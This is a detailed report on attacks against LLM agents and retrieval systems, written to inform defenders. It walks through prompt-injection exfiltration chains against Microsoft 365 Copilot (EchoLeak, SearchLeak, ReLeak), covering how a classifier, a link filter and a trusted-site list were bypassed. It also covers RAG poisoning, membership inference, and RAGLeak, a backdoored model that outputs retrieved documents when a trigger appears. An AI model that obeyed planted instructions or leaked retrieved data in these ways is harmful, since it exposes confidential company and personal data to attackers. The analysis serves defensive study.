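# Security of LLM agents that act on sensitive data, transactions and retrieved documents

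## What these agents do and how they can be attacked

An LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, connected to software tools so that it can choose and carry out the steps of a task. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also open the invoice, check it against the ledger and pay it. Companies use agents to answer questions using confidential files and to remove personal data (information that identifies a person or could be linked to one) from records. Banks and traders connect them to transaction histories, payment systems and live market feeds.

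The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, more concretely describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The second description is more useful for security because the two parts fail differently. Nobody can fully predict what the model will produce, but the software around it is ordinary code, so engineers can write in hard limits, meaning caps or blocks that the model cannot override.

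The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to a customer's bank account falls well outside that advice.

### The loop, and where documents enter it

An agent works in a loop. The scaffolding software combines the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request into one block of text and passes it to the model. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as read a file, send an email or place an order. The scaffolding runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text, including the result, to produce its next step. This repeats until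 the model gives a final answer or the scaffolding stops it.

An office agent asked which suppliers are waiting for payment might search the accounts folder, read four invoices, look up the matching payments and draft a note to the finance manager. The surrounding software carries out each action the model requests, so it can also refuse any of them. But each result becomes input to every later decision, so a sentence in the second invoice can change what the agent does three steps later. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, which are added to the model's input the next time.

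Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to get a company's own documents into that text. Software first cuts the documents into passages and indexes them, typically by a numerical representation of their meaning. When a question arrives, a retriever finds the passages that match it best and places them beside the question in the model's input. The model can then answer from last week's contract instead of its training data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend RAG as a way to reduce invented answers, but warn that external data can bring an attacker's text into the same input. A basic retriever ranks passages by relevance regardless of who wrote them, so it can select a paragraph from a stranger's PDF as easily as one from the board minutes.

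### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The model processes the operator's rules, the user's question and a stranger's PDF as one sequence. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely on the subject, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that "everything eventually gets glued together." He coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

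The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Engineers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent protection, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

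Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels work as intended inside the model. They put different labels on identical passages of ordinary web text, then trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on that activity.

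The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, processed by a small OpenAI model. They found that the labels hardly mattered, because the model identified the type of text by how it sounded. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With the labels removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the classifier gave those same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

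One conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and link it to actual attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the application, and the system obeys, even though the candidate never had access to it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking". Willison distinguishes these attacks from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to say something its maker forbids. He worries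 that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor that doesn't concern them.

David C doubts that prompt injection can be fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. He argues that designers should plan for some attacks to succeed. Ye and colleagues leave slightly more room for a fix. If the fault lies in how today's models represent the source of text, a model trained differently might represent it better. On either view, filters and training for now only lower the odds of a successful attack, and an attacker can usually try again.

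### What needs protecting, and from whom

A threat model states what must be protected, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Security people usually divide what must be protected into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For these agents, confidentiality means that only those entitled to see contracts, medical notes and account details can see them. Integrity means that decisions, records and payments are correct, so that the right supplier gets the right sum. Availability, which is easy to forget, means that the service keeps running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe inputs designed to use up an agent's computing budget. They also describe a case with no attacker at the start, in which a small design flaw makes a group of agents replan endlessly until the system is strained.

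The easiest attack is to send the agent text from outside, which requires only a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as an email address. A compromised supplier is more dangerous because its software is already connected. In one scenario in the agencies' guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of that access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

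Insiders and users who exceed their rights can misuse an agent without hidden text. In another of the scenarios, an employee outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it and nobody set it up to check the employee's. The agencies invented these scenarios as illustrations, but a busy organisation could easily make the mistake in each.

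All of these attackers need an entry point. They can use documents, emails, news and price feeds, as well as database records and transaction descriptions if outsiders can write to a field in them. Tools are another entry point, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a corrupted tool can both run harmful code and return harmful text into the model's input. Attackers can also plant a note in the agent's memory, where it keeps influencing the agent long after its source has gone. Companies already try this for commercial gain. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* reports that Microsoft researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies meant to plant lasting preferences in AI assistants, so that the assistants would recommend those companies later.

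Intrinsec, which sells security services, gathered 36 public cases of attacks on company AI systems, 20 of them real incidents and the rest research demonstrations. Tool abuse and supplier compromise were the largest categories, with six cases each, and indirect prompt injection through retrieved content had five. The firm picked the most notable reports, so the counts are a poor guide to how often each type of attack happens.

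Practitioners mostly take their names for these risks from two lists by OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security problems. In the current list for LLM applications, which OWASP (2026) checked against thousands of real incidents, prompt injection ranks first, "sensitive information disclosure" second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it so hard that few clear cases reach the public record. That may be true, but the low count would also fit a risk that practitioners overrate,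 and companies that sell defences sponsor the project. OWASP's separate list for agents (2025) includes hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused identities or privileges.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered) and a way to communicate externally. The third element makes exfiltration possible, which means sending data to someone not entitled to it. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown the attack since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) identifies EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed company data through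 Microsoft 365 Copilot, as another case.

In a hypothetical case, a building firm gives its LLM assistant access to the shared inbox and the folder of bids and contracts, along with permission to send email. A rival emails an enquiry that looks routine but contains hidden instructions. While summarising the morning's email, the assistant reads the enquiry, follows the instructions, and sends the firm's current bids to the rival.

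The firm could remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant process only mail from staff. This would keep the rival's text from reaching the model, but only until a colleague forwarded the email. The firm would also lose help with enquiries, which were probably the reason it wanted an assistant.

Suppose instead that the assistant can still read the enquiries but not the private data. The hidden instructions may still work, but the assistant has no bids to send. The inbox is full of customers' names and addresses, though, so to limit what an attacker could steal, the firm would have to show the assistant one enquiry at a time. Even then, a hijacked assistant could send fraudulent mail in the firm's name.

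Alternatively, the firm can restrict how the assistant sends data out. The assistant can write drafts for a person to approve and send, or the mail software can deliver only to approved addresses. This option often reduces usefulness the least, and Willison observes that vendors usually fix vulnerabilities this way. It is harder than it looks because loading an image or offering a link for the user to click can also send data out. A person who approves sixty drafts a day may also stop reading them.

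Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) analyses an imaginary email assistant in much the same way and proposes a design rule that no agent should have more than two of the three properties in one session without human supervision. Meta builds agents and promotes its own protective software in the same post, and it supports the rule by reasoning about design, without measurements. The argument seems sound as far as data theft goes.

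The trifecta does not cover an agent that simply takes a wrong action. For example, a trading agent that reads public news and holds no secrets might see a false story about a company and sell the shares at a loss. No data has leaked. There may not even have been a hidden instruction, only a false statement that the agent accepted as true, in which case a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped. Meta partly addresses this by widening the third property to "change state or communicate externally", which includes actions such as making a payment or altering a record. But its rule still permits an agent to combine untrusted input with the power to act, provided it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that this pair can do harm by itself, as the trading example suggests.

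What counts as the worst outcome therefore depends on the job.

| Setting | Main asset | Typical untrusted input | Reversibility of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential documents | Confidentiality of the files | Emails, attachments and shared documents from outsiders | None once a copy is out; the owner can only cut off further access |
| Personal-data detection | Privacy of the people in the records | The records themselves: free text, forms, transcripts | None for a name missed in a published file; an excessive deletion is repairable if the original survives |
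| Financial transactions or feeds | Integrity of money and decisions | Payment descriptions, invoices, news and price data | Partial: a bank may recover a payment, while a trader can usually only offset a bad trade at the new price |

The last column is a fair guide to where a human check is worth the delay. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It is much less clear how well software can reverse an agent's mistakes. In January 2026, NIST asked industry how much progress anyone had made on "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions.

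## EchoLeak: how one email could extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the start-up Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could get company data out of Copilot by emailing one of its users. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it before it became public, and there is no known case of anyone using it against a real company.

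*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Itay Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the flaw, and Willison commented on it. Aim sells protective software for AI systems and Ravia recommends it, so his remarks on the weakness of other defences warrant some caution. But Microsoft confirmed the flaw itself and patched it.

### How a stranger's email ended up beside internal files

Copilot uses RAG to answer an employee's questions from that person's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, and it can read only what the employee asking the question can read. Document permissions did not protect against EchoLeak because the employee was allowed to see everything the attack could take.

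The attacker could reach Copilot through an employee's mailbox because anyone can send email to it. Emails from outsiders are stored in the same searchable place as messages from colleagues, so Copilot can retrieve them together with internal files when the employee asks a question. The attacker did not have to guess the exact question. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the malicious email for questions on various topics.

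EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", which is slightly misleading. *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the employee had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering it. On this account, an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe, but one who used it normally could set off the attack without doing anything careless. The technical accounts are narrower than the description given by Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, who said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Copilot scans a user's email in the background.

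The attack could reach anything in the model's input at that moment. Ravia lists the conversation so far, the files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded by default, such as the names of the user and the company. That is much less than everything the company stores, but the attacker did not need to know what the input contained, because the model could pick out whatever looked most sensitive.

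### Four safeguards that failed in turn

Microsoft's first defence against such attacks was a classifier, a model trained to spot and block hidden instructions in incoming text. It let the email through as ordinary business correspondence. Office mail is full of requests to collect, summarise and pass on information, so one more does not stand out. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training such a filter.

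The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, since Copilot could not send email by itself. Any text in a web address reaches the server that receives the request, so a link in Copilot's answer could send a secret to the attacker if the user clicked it. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link.

An image removed the need for a click, because a browser requests an image from its address as soon as it displays the page. Copilot's link removal had the same gap for images as for links. However, the browser could load images only from a list of trusted sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

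But the list included many of Microsoft's own services, and one Teams service would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address. The user might have seen only a broken image. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the researchers also got it to leave out the email, which would have made a real attack hard to investigate.

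Security engineers use several layers of protection because one may catch an attack that another misses. Four layers that each stop nine attacks in ten would together let through only one in 10,000, assuming that the layers fail independently and that the attacker tries once, at random. But Gruss's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and researchers with that much time can work on one layer until they get past it, then move on to the next.

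The safeguards also failed in different ways. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Of the four safeguards, only the injection classifier was clearly probabilistic. Link removal and the list of trusted sites were hard limits, but they failed too. The browser enforced its list correctly, but the list only restricted which sites the browser could contact, which did not give Microsoft control over where the data ended up.

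### What the official record settles

Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. He said the whole repair took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw, and that part of the delay was spent finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June 2025, the day Microsoft issued its advisory.

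Microsoft probably fixed the flaw in May, although sources differ on whether the fix came then or in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Reddy and Gujral give the same month. The June date probably comes from Microsoft's monthly security release. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* notes that Microsoft added the flaw to its June list after issuing the advisory, and Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* reports Microsoft's statement that customers already had the patch by then. The advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as already fully mitigated on 11 June. Gruss's account, however, allows for the possibility of some last repairs in early June.

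EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, includes both assessments. Both rate the loss of confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft judged that the flaw reached beyond the vulnerable component and gave an attacker limited power to alter data.

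Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cyber agency CISA also records no exploitation. Outsiders can do little to check this because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. On the available evidence, EchoLeak is a research demonstration, although the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Reddy and Gujral, researchers at George Washington University, did not discover the flaw or reproduce the attack. They worked from public information about two months after the disclosure.

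### Does "LLM scope violation" name anything new?

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first example of an "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, making the model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The email exceeded its scope because Copilot gave a message from outside the company some influence over internal files, when it should have had none. Goldman explains the term as a model going beyond the data it is authorised or meant to handle, which doesn't quite fit, since Copilot was authorised to read all the data involved.

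Ravia concedes that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for EchoLeak, but he wants a narrower term because narrow terms have helped engineers before. For example, a "buffer overflow" is a flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Once engineers distinguished the "stack overflow", a buffer overflow in one area of memory, they could build a specific protection against it.

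Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, calling it "an extended variant" of attacks already known from other products. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that persist in agents' memory, uses both terms for EchoLeak.

The new term, "scope violation", covers only some prompt injections. Ravia's definition requires instructions from an untrusted source, so every scope violation is also a prompt injection. The hidden line in David C's CV example is an indirect prompt injection, but it need not be a scope violation because it need not touch any private data.

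The distinction is still useful for designing a defence. An injection filter has to identify malicious text, which is hard when the text resembles normal office mail. Software looking for scope violations could check whether text from outside the company has influenced what happens to internal data. It would need a record of where each piece of data came from, known as provenance, but it wouldn't have to recognise an attack by its wording. Security engineers already call this approach information-flow control, and Microsoft says its researchers have built a system, FIDES, that applies it to agents. The idea is sound, but it had a name before Aim Labs introduced the term "scope violation" and offered a product to detect such violations.

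### Which remedy would have been enough

Reddy and Gujral propose many protections and rate eight of them against each stage of the attack. Their ratings for the final stage, in which data leaves without the user clicking anything, are the most relevant here.

| Remedy | Reddy and Gujral's rating: stops the automatic leak? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label outside text as data that the model must not obey | No | Whether the model respects the label |
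| Answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | No | Whether outside mail really stays out of the input |
| Allow only approved formats in answers | No | Whether images and links are among them |
| Allow only approved web addresses | Yes | Whether an approved service will pass data on |
| Restrict the sites from which the browser loads images | Yes | The same |
| Load images only through a relay that requires a signed address | Yes | Whether an attacker can get an address signed |
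| Ask a person before acting on external content | Yes | Whether the person reads the request and refuses |
| Monitor outgoing data for personal details and suspicious addresses | No | Whether an alarm comes before the data has gone |

These ratings are based on reasoning. The paper mentions "our tests" at one point, but its limitations section states that the two researchers ran no experiments. Some of the ratings also look wrong.

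The second row is the clearest example. Elsewhere in the paper, Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, because without the email in its input, the model has no malicious instructions to follow and the later weaknesses don't matter. They may have marked the remedy as a failure because it doesn't address image loading itself.

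Keeping the two kinds of source apart would therefore have stopped the attack by itself, but it would also have made Copilot considerably less useful. For example, a manager could not ask it to compare a client's latest email with the project plan. Reddy and Gujral would let users include outside email by asking for it, which makes such comparisons possible again but brings back the risk for that question.

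Their ratings for the two lists of approved sites are too generous, because Copilot already had such a list when EchoLeak got past it. A stricter list would have stopped the automatic leak only if every service on it refused to fetch addresses chosen by someone else. The relay in the sixth row meets that condition more directly, because it loads an image only if the company's own software has signed the address. It would therefore reject an address that the model wrote on an attacker's instructions. The relay alone could also have broken the zero-click chain, but a link that escaped the filter could still have leaked data when the user clicked it.

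Requiring the user's approval would also have worked if the user had refused. An employee who sees a request to contact an unfamiliar site has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, but that chance is probably much smaller if several such requests appear every hour.

The labels in the first row look like the weakest option. Reddy and Gujral credit them with preventing the scope violation, but labels made little difference in Ye and colleagues' tests. Microsoft classes its own version, Spotlighting, as probabilistic. It may well reduce successful attacks, but it could not guarantee that it would stop this one.

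### SearchLeak and the return of the same exit

A year after EchoLeak, a different company, the data-security software vendor Varonis, found another way to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, confirms the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and states that Microsoft had already fully mitigated it, with no known exploitation.

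Unlike the similarly named EchoLeak, SearchLeak began with a link and needed one click. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary protection against fraudulent links was unlikely to block it. When the employee clicked, Copilot treated text inside the link as a request the employee had typed. It then searched the employee's data and put what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard that made images and other active content in an answer harmless, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen. The list of trusted sites failed much as before, because it included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data.

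In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email, which can be valuable because titles often contain login codes. The company says the same method could have reached meeting details and private files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it at only 6.5, and said in its advisory that the attack needed action by the user. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's score for EchoLeak was higher than the database's, so small differences between these scores probably don't mean much.

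Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The same was true of several steps in EchoLeak. But such a fix protects only against attacks that use that step. Closing the route through Teams left the one through Bing open. Keeping outside email away from internal files, probably the strongest single remedy for EchoLeak, would not have stopped SearchLeak either, because its instructions arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request.

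A broader rule for the trusted list could have stopped both automatic leaks by excluding any site that fetches addresses supplied by someone else. Varonis now advises companies to check their lists for such services. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it responds to each report by protecting against "the general class of issues, including variants". Eleven months later, this route was still open, though Microsoft may have closed others without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

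In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another attack chain found by Varonis, which combined malicious links with false entries planted in Copilot's memory. On 3 December, the original EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file and computer code as the three routes for extracting data. Microsoft had patched the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks that used them.

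*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a commercial interest because it sells protective software, but the dates of the patches support the complaint. EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks began with an outsider's email, so separating outside mail from internal data should have stopped all four, whichever route the data took out. SearchLeak would still have worked until Microsoft blocked the route it used to send data out or stopped treating text in a link as the user's request.

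## Keeping retrieved documents from the wrong readers

In SharePoint, Google Workspace and similar systems, each document has an access control list (ACL) naming the people and groups who may read it. When an employee tries to open a file, the system checks the list and refuses access if it includes neither the employee nor a group they belong to.

RAG complicates access control because the employee never opens the file and sees only what the model writes from it. Systems such as Microsoft 365 Copilot therefore retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to read. But other people often read the output too. When an assistant drafts an email for an employee, checking that employee's permissions doesn't show whether the recipient is allowed to see the information in it.

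In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft propose a stricter rule they call participant-aware access control. A document may enter the model's input only if every participant in the exchange has permission to read it. Participants include anyone copied on an email and everyone who can read a jointly written document.

### Three employees and four files

Suppose Maria works in finance, Tom in sales and Priya in engineering. Tom emails Maria about a project, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The company has four files that might be relevant.

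| File | Who may read it | Check on Maria alone | Check on Maria and Tom | Check on all three, if Priya is copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Maria, Tom, Priya | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Customer discounts | Maria, Tom | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Salary table | Maria | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Design notes | Tom, Priya | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If the software checks only Maria's permissions, the salary table can reach the model. That alone breaks no rule, since Maria may read the table. But if Tom has hidden an instruction in his email, or the model misjudges what is relevant, the reply could include a colleague's salary. Checking Tom's permissions too keeps the table out of the model's input, so the model cannot reveal its contents. The design notes also stay out, even though Tom and Priya may both read them, because Maria may not and she would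 see the draft.

Maria could read the draft before sending it, but Bhatt and colleagues describe a scenario in which this fails. The model follows a hidden instruction and disguises a confidential figure as an ordinary detail of the reply, so the user sees nothing odd and approves it. A filter on the model's output can miss the disguised figure too, and it has no information about what the recipient is allowed to read.

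Telling the model whom to withhold information from is not a good substitute either. *MuPPET* (2026) compared assistants in group conversations and in matching one-to-one chats. The models leaked sensitive information more often in the group, although their instructions named the participants who should not receive it. That is a reason to put the check in ordinary software outside the model. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes such a design, in which a company's server applies permissions both when it indexes a document and when it retrieves one. Arceo and Narsing tried it in their own open-source software, and Arceo works for Red Hat, which sells AI systems to companies.

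The stricter rule makes an assistant less useful, because a reply to an outside customer could draw only on documents that the customer may already read, and there might be none. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let the assistant ask for the user's consent to use a restricted document if the user reviews each draft. An assistant that sends email on its own has to leave the document out. Asking seems better than relying on the review alone, since a user can answer "May I use the salary table in a reply to Tom?" much more easily than they can tell whether a harmless-looking sentence conceals a number.

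The rule must also clearly define who counts as a participant. EchoLeak's attacker sent an email but was not an intended reader of Copilot's answer, so a system that counted only intended readers would still have admitted the internal files. The lists must also be correct. Bhatt and colleagues leave outdated and mistaken permissions to future work, which is a large gap for a company that has shared folders carelessly for years.

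### Fine-tuning raises the same problem

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of data, such as a company's own documents. What the model learns becomes part of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model then answers questions without opening a file, so there is no ACL to check. A model trained partly on human-resources files might paraphrase a confidential pay policy for anyone who asks.

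Bhatt and colleagues propose giving a person access to the model only if that person is allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it. In the example above, nobody could use a model trained on all four files, because none of the three employees is allowed to read them all. All three could use a model trained only on the project plan, but it would have learned little.

For a middle option, the paper treats permissions as a graph, with people on one side, files on the other, and a line wherever a person may read a file. A biclique is a set of people and a set of files in which every person has a line to every file. The paper's theorem is that a company can safely train a model on the files in a biclique and give it to the people in that biclique, which follows almost at once from the definition.

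Choosing a useful biclique is harder. Maria and Tom form one with the project plan and the discounts, which has four lines. Tom and Priya form another with the project plan and the design notes, also with four. Maria and her three files form one with only three. Finding the biclique with the most lines is impractical in a large company, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL, their software collects every file that everyone on it may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those files. It keeps the combination with the most lines, which is the number of people multiplied by the number of files.

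Bhatt and colleagues support their framework with the email scenario, the theorem and Microsoft's use of an initial version of the shortcut in Copilot Tuning, a product that fine-tunes models on customers' data. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in the approach. They did not test the framework experimentally. A proof is better than a test for showing that unauthorised text stays out, provided that the lists are right and the software applies them correctly. But a proof cannot show how many useful documents the rule excludes or how much worse the answers become, and the paper has no measurements of either.

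Other researchers have done little to fill the gap. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. They found that most proposed protections for stored documents deal with personal data reaching the system's users, and far fewer with confidential files reaching the wrong employees. On scales from 0 to 1, they scored access control 0.65 for relevance in the literature but only 0.17 for maturity.

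### Attacks that pass the permission check

Some services deliberately answer from documents that their users cannot open. For example, a clinic's public assistant might draw on past consultations. The participant-aware rule would forbid this, so a company that wants such a service has to protect the documents in some other way.

Permissions are not enough inside a company either. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that a model can combine several harmless passages into a sensitive conclusion. They favour a second check after retrieval. Before the text reaches the model, software removes names, trade secrets and other details the user is not allowed to see.

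In a data extraction attack, someone who can question the system but should not see its stored text tries to make the model reproduce it. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest form, a direct request, on three small open models. It succeeded in 3–10% of attempts on a collection of medical conversations and in 32–58% on company emails. They counted an attempt as successful if the output overlapped with the retrieved documents by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a success was not necessarily a complete copy. A filter that compared the output with the retrieved text stopped all of these requests.

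Membership inference reveals much less text but can still do harm. An attacker who has a particular record, or knows some of its details, questions the system to find out whether the record is in the collection. If the collection belongs to an addiction clinic, just confirming that someone's record is there reveals something private. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods, including two that serve as audits, one of which lets people check whether a system has taken in their own personal data. The survey warns, however, that privacy studies report leaks in incompatible units, so no typical success rate can be given.

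In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) tested a published membership attack against a system that encrypts each user's documents separately. The attack never succeeded on the four collections they tried, of emails, medical conversations, laws and financial news. This would be expected, because an attacker who fails the system's identity check can search only public documents. The test does not show how well the system resists an attacker who is authorized to query the private collection.

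Poisoning is the planting of false documents in the collection, usually to make the system give a false answer. The attacker needs a way to add text, perhaps as a supplier, a contributor to an internal wiki or the owner of a website that the company indexes. The attack doesn't require any confidential text to leak, and a permission check won't stop the system from using a false price list that everybody may read.

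PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this kind, succeeded 97% of the time on a standard set of questions, according to Xu and colleagues. The attacker knew each target question in advance and planted five passages for it. Knowing the question is a strong assumption, but it is realistic for predictable questions, such as which bank account a supplier uses. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks that begin by corrupting the stored material. Only four of the 56 defence papers describe defences mainly for that stage, which check where documents come from or trace a bad answer back to its source.

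Most other defences against poisoning act later, looking for passages that seem odd or contradict the rest. Well-written false documents are hard to catch this way. RobustRAG, which processes each passage separately before combining the results, offers a guarantee as long as the genuine evidence outweighs the false. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice test, but for only 31–38% on the version without answer choices.

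### RAGLeak and the tampered model

None of these attacks alters the model itself. Chen and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2026, examines a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through a component it gets from someone else, in this case the language model. The attacker publishes a tampered model or supplies one as a service, and the victim connects it to its own documents. The attacker never accesses the document collection or the retriever directly, but must be able to query the finished system.

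The tampered model answers ordinary questions normally. When a question contains a secret signal, it instead outputs the documents the retriever has just fetched, three at a time in these tests. Chen and colleagues tested this on HealthCareMagic-100k (medical conversations), EnronQA (emails from the former energy company Enron) and CodeSearchNet (program code). The ranges below cover three models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Mistral.

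| Collection | Untampered model, ordinary questions | Untampered model, direct requests for the text | Tampered model, secret signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 3–10% | 91–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 32–58% | 58–73% |
| Program code | 40–44% | 52–67% | 86–88% |

In the last row, an untampered model (first column) met the researchers' definition of a leak in over 40% of ordinary coding questions, probably because a normal answer often resembles the retrieved code. The attack therefore accounts for only part of the tampered model's 86–88%. This problem does not affect the medical result.

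A company that tested the model on its usual tasks would probably not notice the tampering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality scores of the tampered and untampered models differed by at most 0.02 on the medical and email questions and by at most 0.03 on code. None of the three detectors the researchers tried on the output lowered the attack's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The filter that had stopped every direct request was almost useless, because the leaked text no longer resembled the original documents.

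Training the model further on clean data did not reliably remove the fault. The success rate fell by at most two points on medical conversations and remained between 54% and 86% on emails and code.

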